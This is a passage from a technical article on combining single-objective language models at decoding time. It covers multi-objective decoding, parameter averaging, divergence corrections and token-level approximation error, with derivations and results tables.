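J_w(π) = Σ_i w_i V_i − β Σ_i w_i KL(π ‖ π_i).

The policy that maximises this is the one with the lowest average KL divergence to the single-objective models, which is how Heskes defines the logarithmic pool. The identity behind that pool turns the average into KL(π‖π_w) − log Z, and the objective becomes

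J_w(π) = Σ_i w_i V_i + β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_w).

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) uses the same identity to solve a related problem, in which training penalises one policy for moving away from several references at once.

The last term is the loss from using any policy other than the geometric mixture. For the arithmetic mixture in the example, the loss is 0.023. At the optimum it vanishes, and the soft value for the weighted reward is

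V_w = Σ_i w_i V_i + β log Z.

In the example, V_1 and V_2 are both log(13.87/4), or 1.243. The logarithm of 0.787 is −0.239, and 1.243 − 0.239 = 1.004, which matches the score in the table.

The weighted average of the soft values, Σ_i w_i V_i, is what the developer would get if every objective could have its own ideal policy. The best single policy falls short of this by −β log Z, which is zero if the models agree completely and grows as they diverge. In the example, tuning for accuracy alone raises the penalised accuracy score from the reference's 0.875 to 1.243, a gain of 0.368. Tuning for both objectives raises the combined score by only 0.129, about a third as much.

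A developer can calculate this shortfall without knowing the rewards, because Z depends only on the models' probabilities. For two models, Z is the average of (π_2/π_1)^(w_2) over responses drawn from π_1, so the developer can estimate it by sampling from one model and scoring the samples with both. The estimate is unreliable for long responses, because a few rare samples may dominate the average.

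The same four responses show what happens as the penalty gets weaker:

| β | Plain explanation, each model | Plain explanation, mixture | Z | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.938 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 0.323 | 0.410 | 0.787 | 0.239 |
| 0.5 | 0.262 | 0.560 | 0.468 | 0.380 |
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.987 | 0.007 | 0.499 |

At β = 0.1, each specialist almost always gives the answer that scores best on its own objective, so their output distributions hardly overlap. The loss from compromising between the objectives still levels off near 0.5, because the best reward on each objective separately is 2 and the best weighted reward is 1.5. The mixture gives the plain explanation 99% of the time, even though each specialist gives it less than 1% of the time. Computing the mixture in practice would require accurate estimates of these very small probabilities.

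Small disagreements between models also compound over a long text. If the next-token distributions of two models have a Chernoff coefficient of 0.99 at every step, whatever the preceding text, then Z for 200-token responses is 0.99^200, or about 0.13.

*Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues, 2018) trained one policy to stack Lego blocks and another to avoid an obstacle. The training rewarded randomness, which amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform reference. The paper then averaged the two policies' action values, which estimate how well the robot will do after each possible movement. With the obstacle in place, the stacking policy hit it in all 10 attempts and stacked the blocks in 3, while the avoidance policy never stacked them. The combined policy stacked the blocks and avoided the obstacle in all 10 attempts.

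Averaging action values gives an overestimate because it assumes that, from the next step onwards, each task can go as well as if it were the only one. Haarnoja and colleagues proved that this overestimate is at most a divergence between the two policies, accumulated over future steps. At each step, the divergence is −2 times the logarithm of the equal-weight Chernoff coefficient. In *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018) replaced the bound with an exact correction, the step-by-step counterpart of β log Z. Computing this correction requires considering every possible future, so they trained a neural network to estimate it.

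### What the theorem assumes

The derivation uses six premises:

1. The overall goal is a weighted sum of the rewards. The weights may depend on the prompt but not on the response. A goal such as making the lowest of several rewards as high as possible is not of this form.
2. All the models have the same reference. Otherwise the copies of π_ref in the product do not combine into one.
3. All the models have the same β. The factor β converts log-probability ratios into rewards, so with different values the exponents would no longer be the weights.
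4. The penalty is reverse KL. It makes the optimal policy an exponential function of the reward, and exponentials turn sums into products.
5. Each π_i is the exact optimum for R_i. Real training only gets near it. Since every model is optimal for its implicit reward, the geometric mixture is then the optimum for a weighted sum of implicit rewards, which may differ from the intended ones.
6. The probabilities are those of whole responses, and Z is a sum over all of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible responses of just 20 tokens, so no program can compute the sum directly. Averaging logits token by token only approximates the mixture.

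## How does multi-objective decoding apply the result, and how well does it work?

Multi-objective decoding (MOD) searches for the geometric mixture's most probable response instead of sampling from the mixture. It therefore doesn't need the normalising sum Z, which nobody can compute for complete responses. Z is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect which one is most probable.

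### The algorithm

The inputs are a prompt x, the single-objective models π_i, their weights w_i, a maximum length and the number K of partial responses to keep at each step. Under the reverse KL penalty, the reference model is not needed. Each partial response has a score,

S(y_1 … y_t) = Σ_i w_i log π_i(y_1 … y_t | x),

which is the logarithm of the geometric mixture before normalisation. The program then proceeds as follows:

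1. It starts with an empty response, whose score is 0.
2. It runs every model on the prompt and each partial response, which gives a log-probability for every possible next token.
3. For each token v, it adds Σ_i w_i log π_i(v | x, y_1 … y_{t−1}) to the score of the partial response.
4. It keeps the K extensions with the highest scores and discards the rest.
5. It sets aside any response that has ended or reached the maximum length, and returns to step 2 with the others. When none are left, it outputs the finished response with the highest score.

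This procedure is called beam search. With K = 1 it becomes greedy search, which takes the token with the highest averaged logit at every step. Shi and colleagues used K = 1 in their experiments. A larger K requires log-probabilities instead of logits, because the two differ by a constant that varies between partial responses. The search is approximate for any K, since a token discarded early might have led to the best response. Weights can also be negative, as long as all the weights sum to one, and a negative weight pushes the response away from its objective.

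Shi and colleagues justify searching instead of sampling by restating the goal. Among all responses whose weighted reward r(y) = Σ_i w_i R_i(y) reaches some threshold, they want the one that the reference model considers most probable. The mixture's most probable response, y*, meets this goal when the threshold is r(y*). The mixture is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), so y* has the highest value of this product. If another response reached the threshold and had a higher reference probability, its product would be higher still, which is impossible. The user does not choose the threshold, which is determined by the prompt, the weights and β.

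In the earlier example about inflation, the mixture gives the plain explanation a probability of 0.41. Sampling would produce it 41% of the time, but an exact search produces it every time. The search also returns it for every weight on accuracy between 0.25 and 0.75, because it has the highest weighted reward throughout that range. For a single prompt, changing the weights may therefore have no effect until the response suddenly switches. The change looks gradual only on average over many prompts.

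Searching also makes it harder to check for over-optimisation. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that higher rewards alone do not fully justify a method. The standard check is to measure the KL divergence from the reference, but they could not do this in the usual way because MOD does not define a policy to sample from, so they printed example responses instead. Treating MOD as a policy that gives its chosen response a probability of 1 would make the divergence −log π_ref(y), but that number grows with the length of the response and is large even for greedy search with the reference model itself.

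### Summaries and assistants

The original experiments from 2024 used small models that are now several generations old, so the comparisons between methods matter more than the scores. However, research on blending has been slow to adopt newer models, and Lee and colleagues still used LLaMA-2-7B in 2026.

In the first experiment, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B to summarise Reddit posts and used the result as the reference model. They then used PPO to tune one copy for summary quality and another for faithfulness to the post. On 2,000 test prompts, they compared MOD with parameter averaging (rewarded soups) and with PPO retraining on the weighted reward, using eleven weightings. MOD generally achieved the best trade-offs. Retraining optimises the weighted reward directly, so its weaker results probably reflect the difficulty of PPO training more than a limit on what retraining can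 achieve.

The second experiment tuned three copies of the same base model as assistants, one for helpfulness, one for harmlessness and one for humour. MOD clearly beat parameter averaging for every pair of objectives, but retraining did better at balancing harmlessness against humour. Shi and colleagues also combined all three models at ten mixed weightings. The scores below are weighted rewards, and the last column is calculated from the published averages for the three individual models.

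| Weights (helpful, harmless, humour) | MOD | Parameter averaging | Best specialist alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.18 | 1.35 (humour) |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.27 (harmless) |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.05 (humour) |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.81 (humour) |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.93 (harmless) |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.66 (humour) |
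| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.46 (humour) |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.70 (humour) |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.83 (helpful) |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.19 | 1.27 | 1.37 (helpful) |

MOD beats parameter averaging in seven rows and loses in three. The paper's headline 12.8% overall improvement comes from the row with equal weights, where MOD scores 0.44 and parameter averaging scores 0.39. The percentage does not mean much, because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every reward would not change any model's behaviour but would shrink the improvement to 3.6%.

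The last column shows that at every one of these weightings, one of the specialists alone earns a higher weighted reward than either blend. This is consistent with the theorem, because the geometric mixture maximises the weighted reward minus the KL penalty, and a specialist can earn more reward by moving further from the reference. We can't tell whether that happened here without the KL measurements.

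A specialist also does not give users the balance they asked for. The humour model has the highest score at equal weights, but its average helpfulness is −0.11, compared with 0.15 for MOD and 0.49 for parameter averaging. A fairer comparison for MOD is the arithmetic mixture of the specialists, which would score 0.41 at equal weights. MOD scores higher than this mixture in nine rows and about the same in the other.

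The same reward models guided the PPO training and scored the results, so responses that exploited a flaw in a reward model could still score well. Lee and colleagues later tested other methods for this problem by rescoring existing responses with reward models not used in training. The top methods kept their order, but scores collapsed for Rewards-in-Context, which writes target rewards into the prompt.

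Two further experiments used DPO. With Alpaca-7B as the reference model, Shi and colleagues tuned one model on judgments of which response was better and another on judgments of which was safer. On 200 prompts, MOD generally beat parameter averaging but did slightly worse than MODPO, a form of DPO that retrains the model for each weighting.

The other experiment combined three Mistral-7B models tuned for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, with training deliberately stopped early. With equal weights, MOD averaged 59.5 across five quality ratings, compared with 57.8 for parameter averaging and 59.0 for the best individual model. It also scored higher than all three individual models on every rating. These objectives probably conflict less than helpfulness and harmlessness do, and combining models helps more when their objectives are mostly compatible.

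### Three models of different sizes

The coding model and the two larger assistants that Shi and colleagues combined all come from the TÜLU 2 family. Because the models differ in size, there are no parameter-averaging results for comparison. The coding model, CodeTÜLU, was fine-tuned on examples of code. The assistants were tuned with DPO, one on comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness (HH) and the other on general feedback (Ultra). The weights are listed in the order CodeTÜLU, HH, Ultra.

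| | Reasoning (BBH) | Maths (GSM) | Toxicity (ToxiGen, lower is better) | Coding (Codex@1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeTÜLU, 7B | 49.1 | 33 | 5 | 41.68 |
| TÜLU HH, 13B | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0 | 26.2 |
| TÜLU Ultra, 13B | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| MOD 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 55.74 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 21.95 |
| MOD 0.57, 0.1, 0.33 | 55 | 49 | 0.63 | 35.37 |
| MOD 0.75, 0.1, 0.15 | 52.96 | 44 | 0.58 | 45.12 |

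The paper reports that the last blend nearly eliminates toxicity and improves the other three scores by 7.9% to 33.3% over CodeTÜLU alone. The largest improvement is in maths, where CodeTÜLU is by far the weakest of the three models, and the blend's score of 44 is still below those of both larger models. No blend matches Ultra in maths. With equal weights, the coding score falls to 21.95, which is lower than any of the three models scores alone.

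All three blends score higher in reasoning than any of their member models, and the last one also scores higher in coding than the coding specialist. Shi and colleagues say they did not select these three weightings carefully. In a separate test that combined only CodeTÜLU and HH, equal weights produced scores of 56.4 in reasoning and 47.5 in maths, both higher than either model's own score. The coding score was 36.6, which is between the two models' scores.

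These gains are evidence that averaging the logits of different models can improve accuracy. The theorem from the previous section does not explain them, because the three models do not share a reference and CodeTÜLU was not tuned on a reward. The results also show that a blend can lose a skill that only one model has if that model's weight is too low.

### Averaging the parameters instead

If θ_i stands for all the parameters of model i, rewarded soups produces a single network with the parameters

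θ = Σ_i w_i θ_i.

The models need a common design and starting point so that each parameter plays a similar role in all of them. Ideally, for each weighting of the rewards, some average of the specialists' parameters would give the optimal policy, but Shi and colleagues prove that this is not guaranteed.

The counterexample for the reverse KL penalty has three possible responses, each with the same probability under the reference, and β is 1. Reward R_i is 1 for response i and 0 for the others, so the optimal policy for R_i can have a logit of 1 for response i and 0 for the others. The network has two layers, and each specialist produces its logit of 1 by multiplying a 1 in the first layer by a 1 in the second, using a hidden unit that the other specialists leave at zero.

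Averaging the parameters multiplies both of these numbers by the weight, so the logit of response i becomes w_i² instead of w_i. With weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the results are:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits, optimal policy and MOD | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Probabilities, optimal policy and MOD | 0.230 | 0.321 | 0.448 |
| Logits, parameter averaging | 0 | 1/9 | 4/9 |
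| Probabilities, parameter averaging | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.424 |

The MOD rows refer to the distribution from which the search picks its response. Parameter averaging ends up too close to the reference. Replacing the weights with other coefficients λ_i does not fix this. Their squares would have to equal t, t + 1/3 and t + 2/3 for some t ≥ 0, since adding a constant to all logits does not change the distribution. The coefficients would then sum to at least 1.39, but they must sum to 1.

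The theorem shows that such networks exist, but it doesn't show that real networks miss the optimum by much. In this example, the probabilities are off by at most about 0.04.

There is also a case in which the two methods are identical. The last layer of a language model usually multiplies a vector h, computed by the earlier layers, by a matrix A to obtain the logits. If tuning has changed only this matrix, h is the same in all the models, and

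Σ_i w_i (A_i h) = (Σ_i w_i A_i) h.

The left side is MOD and the right side is parameter averaging, so a single averaged network produces the same logits as MOD with no extra computation. If tuning changes earlier layers, the models compute different vectors h and the equality generally fails.

Shi and colleagues also show how parameter averaging can fail. Attention layers, which relate each token to others in the text, multiply two sets of parameters together. Reversing the sign of both sets leaves the network's output unchanged, but averaging the reversed parameters with the originals makes them partly cancel. The researchers reversed these signs in the last two layers of one of two T5-large models tuned for relevance and factuality. Parameter averaging had been about as good as MOD before the change and was noticeably worse after it. Ordinary tuning from a shared starting point is unlikely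 to reverse signs like this, so the test provides little evidence about typical models, but it does show that MOD depends only on the models' outputs, whereas parameter averaging also depends on how the models compute them.

### Merging first, then guiding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Merge and Guide*, try to improve parameter averaging by changing what the original models are trained on. They illustrate the problem with a "model" that has just two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

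R_1 = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

R_2 = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The best parameters are (1, 1) for the first reward and (3, −1) for the second, and their average is (2, 0). But the second reward is four times as sensitive to y, so the best y at equal weights is closer to the second reward's optimum, and the best parameters are (2, −0.6). The equally weighted reward is −2.6 there and −3.5 at (2, 0).

Bone Soup trains each model on a mixture of the rewards. If one model is trained with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and the other with 0.4 and 0.6, averaging them gives about (2, −0.58), which is almost optimal. For other balances, it finds the combination of the two training mixtures that adds up to the requested weights. A user who wants 0.6 and 0.4 gets the first model, while one who wants 0.8 and 0.2 gets twice the first model minus the second, which extrapolates beyond both.

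In theory, MOD would gain nothing from using models trained on mixed rewards instead of single rewards. The logarithm of an optimal policy is linear in the reward, so combining exactly optimal policies gives the same result in either case. In practice, mixed rewards might help, because Xie and colleagues found that they made PPO training more stable. With a single reward, the KL divergence rose faster, so they had to stop training earlier.

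The full method, called MAGE, adds guidance during generation. For each objective, Xie and colleagues train a value model, which predicts the final reward for every possible next token. They average the parameters of these value models to obtain a single guide V, and at each step the program picks the token with the highest value of

π_merged(v) · exp(γ V(v)),

where π_merged is the Bone Soup model for the requested weights and γ sets the strength of the guidance. The merged starting model matters because a guide can only reweight the options it is given. When Xie and colleagues guided one fixed model towards different balances of faithfulness and summary quality, the results stayed in a narrow range whatever the value of γ. Models merged for each balance covered a much wider range and achieved better trade-offs.

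Xie and colleagues criticize MOD for needing a lot of memory and relying too heavily on the abilities of the specialist models. The second criticism applies to any method that combines already trained models, including rewarded soups. MAGE avoids it only by training new models, which requires access to the rewards.

### Running costs

The methods divide the work between training and generation differently. In this table, M is the number of objectives and N the number of weightings that users want.

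| | Training runs | Network passes per token | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | N | 1 | All reward models |
| Rewarded soups | M | 1 | Same design and starting point |
| MOD | M | M | Same vocabulary |
| MAGE with trained value models | 2M | 2 | All reward models, same design and starting point |

Each of Shi and colleagues' PPO runs used three parallel workers on A6000 GPUs for 18 hours, or 54 worker-hours, so the three specialists took 162 worker-hours. Retraining for each of the ten mixed weightings as well would have brought the total to 702. DPO took only 6 worker-hours per model, which weakens the case for avoiding retraining when only a few weightings are needed.

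During generation, MOD needs memory for the networks and for each model's cache of intermediate results for the text so far. At two bytes per number, the cache for LLaMA2-7B takes about half a megabyte per token, so a 4,000-token conversation adds about 2 gigabytes per objective. Low-rank adapters on a shared network still need separate caches, because each adapter changes the intermediate results. Running the models in parallel on separate machines can keep the delay close to that of the slowest model.

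MOD has an advantage when many people use the same system. The models' computations for a given text do not depend on how the objectives are weighted, so one set of models can serve users with different weightings at the same time. Parameter averaging needs a different network for each weighting.

### MOD in more recent research

By 2026 MOD had become a standard point of comparison, although several papers discuss it without running it. *LLMdoctor* (2026) proposes another way to steer a model during generation. It uses MOD as a baseline for balancing helpfulness and harmlessness, along with rewarded soups, retraining and a method based on token-level reward models. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) looks for a small set of policies that can serve many weightings of the objectives. It runs MOD with the original code and models, using greedy search, and like the original paper it measures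 only the reward, not the KL penalty.

The strongest competitors are now single models that take the objective weights as part of their input. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, trained such a model from Llama-2-7B and compared it with other methods by hypervolume. With two objectives, hypervolume is the area, measured from a fixed low point, of all score pairs that at least one of a method's results matches or beats on both objectives. A larger hypervolume means better and more varied trade-offs.

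| | Humour and helpfulness | Harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioned model | 14.18 | 10.22 |
| Retraining | 6.77 | 9.05 |
| Rewarded soups | 6.10 | 8.91 |

The comparison with retraining is uneven because He and colleagues tested retraining at only five weightings and the other two methods at eleven, and extra points can increase the area but never reduce it. The comparison with rewarded soups does not have this problem. With both multi-objective decoding and rewarded soups, raising the weight on an objective almost always shifted the results towards it.

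He and colleagues object to decoding-time methods such as MOD because they slow down generation, but did not include MOD among their baselines. MOD usually beat rewarded soups in the 2024 experiments, and conditioned models beat rewarded soups in the 2026 ones, but this doesn't establish how MOD compares with conditioned models. MOD's margins in 2024 were mostly modest, so it would need a much larger lead over rewarded soups to match the conditioned model on humour and helpfulness. On harmlessness and helpfulness, the conditioned model's lead over rewarded soups is small enough that either it or MOD could be better.

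## What is lost when models are combined token by token?

Averaging logits token by token only approximates the geometric mixture of complete responses. The average at each step depends on the probability each model assigns to the next token, but not on how much the models' distributions over the rest of the response overlap. Even when every model assigns a token a reasonably high probability, their distributions over the text that follows may barely overlap.

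### The missing factor

Write s for the prompt together with the response so far, and v for a possible next token. The token-level product, which is what a program gets by averaging logits, is

q(v | s) = (1/z(s)) · Π_i π_i(v | s)^{w_i},

where z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one.

Under the whole-response mixture, the probability of v is the total probability of all responses that begin with s and then v, divided by the total for all responses that begin with s. Let u be the rest of the response after v. Each model gives v followed by u a probability of π_i(v | s) · π_i(u | s, v). Raising these probabilities to their weights, multiplying them and summing over every possible u gives

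Π_i π_i(v | s)^{w_i} · Z(s, v), where Z(s, v) = Σ_u Π_i π_i(u | s, v)^{w_i}.

Z(s, v) is the Chernoff coefficient of the continuations, which measures how far the models agree about what follows v. Rescaling over all candidate tokens gives the exact next-token distribution:

π_w(v | s) = q(v | s) · Z(s, v) / Σ_{v'} q(v' | s) · Z(s, v').

Averaging logits is therefore exact only if Z(s, v) is the same for every candidate token. Otherwise it gives too much probability to tokens after which the models disagree and too little to tokens after which they agree.

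Nothing follows the token that ends the response, so its coefficient is 1, the highest possible value. At any given point, the whole-response mixture is therefore at least as likely to stop as the token-level product is.

With two models and weights w and 1 − w, the coefficient is a Rényi divergence in another form. The Rényi divergence of order w between distributions P and Q is

D_w(P ‖ Q) = −log [Σ_u P(u)^w Q(u)^{1−w}] / (1 − w),

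so Z(s, v) = exp(−(1 − w) · D_w), where D_w compares the two models' continuations after v.

KL divergence also explains the difference. The whole-response mixture has the lowest average KL divergence to the single-objective models. The divergence over a complete response is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over texts sampled from the policy. The token-level product minimises the divergence at each step separately, without accounting for how the current token affects which steps come later. The whole-response mixture can have a slightly higher divergence at the current token if that leads to text where later divergences are lower.

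Like Z, Z(s, v) is a sum over too many texts to compute. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, describe the same obstacle for a single model. A tokenizer splits any text in one fixed way, and GPT-2's tokenizer turns "the" into a single token. The model can nevertheless produce "t" followed by "he", a sequence that never occurs in its training data. Ruling out such sequences exactly would require multiplying each next-token probability by the chance that the rest of the text will follow the fixed splitting. That chance is again a sum over all possible continuations, so Vieira and colleagues offer a local approximation that takes less computation. They then use some extra computation to reduce the error from ignoring later tokens.

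### Two openings that look equally good

Suppose we combine two models with equal weight, and both give the first tokens a and b a probability of 0.5 each. After b, the models give identical probabilities for every later token. After a, each later token is one of two words, to which the first model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the second gives 0.1 and 0.9.

Nothing in the first step distinguishes a from b, so the token-level product gives each a probability of 0.5. The coefficient for one token after a is √(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.6. If n such tokens follow, Z(a) = 0.6^n and Z(b) = 1. The exact probability of a is therefore 0.6^n / (1 + 0.6^n).

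| Later tokens | Z(a) | P(a), token-level product | P(a), whole-response mixture | Penalised score lost (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.5 | 0.072 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.5 | 0.006 | 1.87 |

Listing the complete responses is an easy way to check the answer when there is only one later token. The first model assigns probabilities of 0.45 and 0.05 to the two responses that begin with *a*, and the second model swaps these probabilities. Both models assign *b* a probability of 0.5. The square roots of the products are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.5, which sum to 0.8, so the responses that begin with *a* have a combined probability of 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375.

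The last column is β times the KL divergence from the token-level product to the whole-response mixture. By the earlier proof, which holds for any policy, this is how far the token-level product scores below the optimum on the weighted objective.

Suppose the reference model gives a and b equal probability, and does the same for the two words at every later step. The two specialists' preferences then cancel at each step, so the token-level product is identical to the reference model. A policy that always begins with b would be better. With β = 1 and five later tokens, every response that begins with b has a weighted reward of 0, while every response that begins with a has a weighted reward of 5 · log 0.6, or −2.55.

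The error comes from differences between the coefficients, not from the size of the disagreement. If the models disagreed as much about the text after b as about the text after a, Z(a) and Z(b) would be equal and averaging logits would be exact, however small both coefficients were.

The problem is slightly different when searching for the best response, as multi-objective decoding does. If a beam search adds up weighted log-probabilities without rescaling them, each partial response's score reflects the models' past disagreement. With one later token, the scores correspond to 0.15, 0.15 and 0.5, and a search that keeps both openings will correctly choose b. Applying softmax to the averaged logits at every step and adding up the logarithms of the results would remove this information. Greedy search keeps only one partial response, so it cannot go back to b after choosing a.

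### The same error in reinforcement learning

The same problem arises when robotics researchers average action values. In text generation, an action is a token, and the counterpart of its action value is the soft value of the text that ends with it. For reward R_i, the soft value of a prefix s is

V_i(s) = β log Σ_u π_ref(u | s) exp(R_i(s, u)/β),

where u runs over all ways to finish the response. This is the best penalised reward attainable from s onwards. Summing the formula for the optimal policy over continuations gives its next-token distribution:

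π_i(v | s) = π_ref(v | s) · exp((V_i(s, v) − V_i(s))/β).

Multiplying these distributions, with weights that sum to one, shows that the token-level product is proportional to

π_ref(v | s) · exp(Σ_i w_i V_i(s, v)/β).

It uses the weighted average of the soft values. The optimal policy for the weighted reward has the same form, but it uses the soft value of the weighted reward, which the result from the earlier section gives as

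V_w(s, v) = Σ_i w_i V_i(s, v) + β log Z(s, v).

Because log Z(s, v) is never positive, the average is too high unless the models agree completely. In the example, each model can do as well after a as after b, so all four single-objective soft values are 0. But each model's value for a holds only if that model alone generates all the later words. The soft value of a for the weighted reward is n · log 0.6.

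Haarnoja and colleagues bound how far the average can be too high by adding up the divergence between the two policies as an adversary chooses every future action to maximise it. A second theorem bounds the loss from acting on the averaged values. They describe this bound as probably quite loose, but it shrinks as the policies come closer together. Policies that always choose a single action therefore combine badly, since their divergence is infinite unless they are identical, while policies that spread their probability over many actions overlap more.

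In one favourable case, Haarnoja and colleagues trained one policy for a simulated robot arm to push a cylinder to a particular horizontal position and another to push it to a particular vertical position. Neither task restricted the other coordinate, so many actions could serve both goals. For three target points, the combined policies missed by average distances of 0.11, 0.09 and 0.15, compared with 0.11, 0.12 and 0.18 for policies trained directly on the same points.

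Hunt and colleagues replaced the adversary's maximum with the correct average. Their Theorem 3.2 covers any weighting b of two rewards and states that the optimal action value is

Q_b(s, a) = b · Q_1(s, a) + (1 − b) · Q_2(s, a) − C_b(s, a).

For text, where the chosen token fully determines the next state and there is no discounting of later rewards, the equation that defines the correction becomes

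exp(−C_b(s, v)/β) = Σ_{v'} π_1(v' | s, v)^b · π_2(v' | s, v)^{1−b} · exp(−C_b((s, v), v')/β).

The Chernoff coefficient satisfies the same recursion, since the coefficient after v is the sum, over next tokens v', of the weighted product times the coefficient after v'. Therefore C_b(s, v) = −β log Z(s, v), and the divergence correction is the factor missing from the token-level product, expressed as a value.

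The proof works by induction. It starts with the averaged action values and a correction of zero, then repeatedly updates each value using the values one step later. Each update extends the correction to include disagreement one step further ahead, and the updates converge to the optimal values. In the example with five later tokens, looking one step ahead would reduce the probability of a from 0.5 to 0.375, and looking two steps ahead would reduce it to 0.265, compared with the exact value of 0.072. Even one step of look-ahead requires running every model on each candidate token, so it is practical only for a short list of candidates.

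Hunt and colleagues also built tasks in which averaging should fail. In one, a moving point earns a reward of 1 on the first task in one square, 1 on the second task in another, and 0.75 on both tasks in a third. With equal weights, the first two squares are worth 0.5 each and the shared square is worth 0.75. Each single-task policy moves the point toward its own square, and because those squares lie in roughly the same direction, the policies choose similar actions at first. The averaged action values also favoured that direction. With the correction, the point went to the shared square. Averaging also did badly on similar tasks with a jointed arm, a jumping ball and a simulated ant, but it worked well in a grid world where one task rewarded moving left and the other moving up.

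Like Z, the correction depends only on the policies and the weights. To cover different weights, Hunt and colleagues either trained a network that takes b as an input or learned the correction at b = 0.5 and multiplied it by 4b(1 − b). The scaling would be correct if the policies were bell-shaped with equal width and the correction did not depend on the action. It worked almost as well as the network on every task except the moving point. The same proof covers more than two policies, but the correction is then harder to estimate. Learned value models also look ahead, but they predict rewards instead of disagreement.

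### Physicists who are also authors

Chan and colleagues compared the two kinds of mixture on real text. They prompted GPT-2 with "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and treated the prompted models as two distributions to multiply. The product should favour physicists who are also authors. A beam search guided by the token-level product found 200 short completions, each ending in a full stop. The researchers then scored every completion by the token-level product and by the product of its two whole-completion probabilities.

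The rankings differed considerably. The token-level product gave relatively too much probability to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." Words such as "a" and "my" are likely first words after either prompt, so the product favors them at the first step even if the two prompts lead to different continuations.

As a check, Chan and colleagues scored the same completions with an explicit prompt, "My favorite physicist and author is". The whole-completion scores correlated with the scores from this prompt at 0.958, while the token-level scores correlated at only 0.090, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

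The test probably exaggerates the difference. The token-level product selected the 200 completions, so all of them score fairly well by that measure, and a narrow range of scores tends to weaken a correlation. The two prompts concern different kinds of people, whereas two models tuned from one reference are usually given the same question. The experiment also multiplied the probabilities without taking roots, which makes the product sharper than a geometric mixture. Even so, the error is in the direction the formula predicts, and it appeared in completions only a few words long.

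On tasks with right answers, the difference was much smaller. In one test, Chan and colleagues combined two prompts for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, and asked it to alphabetize words. The prompts alone had expected accuracies of 26.2% and 25.7%. The token-level product reached 26.2%. Sequential Monte Carlo, which approximates the whole-response mixture by keeping and reweighting several partial responses, reached 28.5%. The confidence intervals overlap slightly. Keeping only one partial response amounts to the token-level method. Across the models and tasks they tested, accuracy for the product tended to rise when the sampler went from one partial response to a few, then levelled off by about ten.

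### Comparisons with retrained models

The best evidence for token-level blending comes from DeRa, which blends a tuned model with its reference to imitate a model trained with a different penalty strength. Liu and colleagues present their next-token formula as an approximation and test it against models they retrained at those strengths.

In the first test, the reward was a simple rule. T5-small, a small summarisation model, received 0 if its summary was between 40 and 50 tokens long and −1 otherwise. Liu and colleagues tuned it with β = 0.1, then used blending to approximate models tuned with other values of β. The blends earned about the same length reward as models retrained with those values and had a similar distribution of summary lengths.

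The second test used a larger model, T5-Large, to summarise Reddit posts, with a reward model fitted to human preferences. The blending parameter λ ranged from 0.5 to 10, corresponding to penalty strengths from 0.2 down to 0.01. For each of 1,000 posts, another language model, PaLM 2, judged which of two summaries was better. The blends and the retrained models had similar win rates, even when λ exceeded 1. Blending correctly indicated that a penalty weaker than 0.1 would produce better summaries. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with DPO, the results for blends and retrained models were again correlated.

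Blending also helped predict how doubling the penalty would affect Zephyr-7B, a chat model. The blend at λ = 0.5 scored almost as well as the original on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, which suggested that the change would do little harm. A model retrained with the doubled penalty did score about the same as the original.

Liu and colleagues also used a more sensitive measure, which was how often each model gave a higher average log-probability per token to the summary that people preferred. On this measure, blends and retrained models were close at small λ but differed more as λ increased. The first tests may have missed differences of this kind, because win rates and average lengths can match even when two models give quite different probabilities to individual responses.

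The formula shows why large values of λ are difficult. Suppose the reference gives two words a probability of 0.5 each and the tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The coefficient for this token, 0.9^λ · 0.5^{1−λ} + 0.1^λ · 0.5^{1−λ}, is 0.89 at λ = 0.5, 1.64 at λ = 2 and about 179 at λ = 10. It can exceed 1 when λ is above 1 because the reference's weight, 1 − λ, is then negative. In that case the token-level product has the opposite error and gives too little probability to tokens that lead to disagreement between the tuned model and the reference. Since the coefficients can be very large, small differences between candidate tokens can have large effects.

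These experiments do not show that blending two single-objective models is equally accurate, because a tuned model is likely to be closer to its reference than to a model tuned for a conflicting objective. In the two-word example, the equal-weight coefficient is 0.89 for the tuned model and the reference, but 0.6 for two models tuned in opposite directions. After ten such tokens, the coefficients fall to 0.33 and 0.006. The retrained models are also approximate optima, so a close match shows only that two approximations agree.

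### When should the gap be small?

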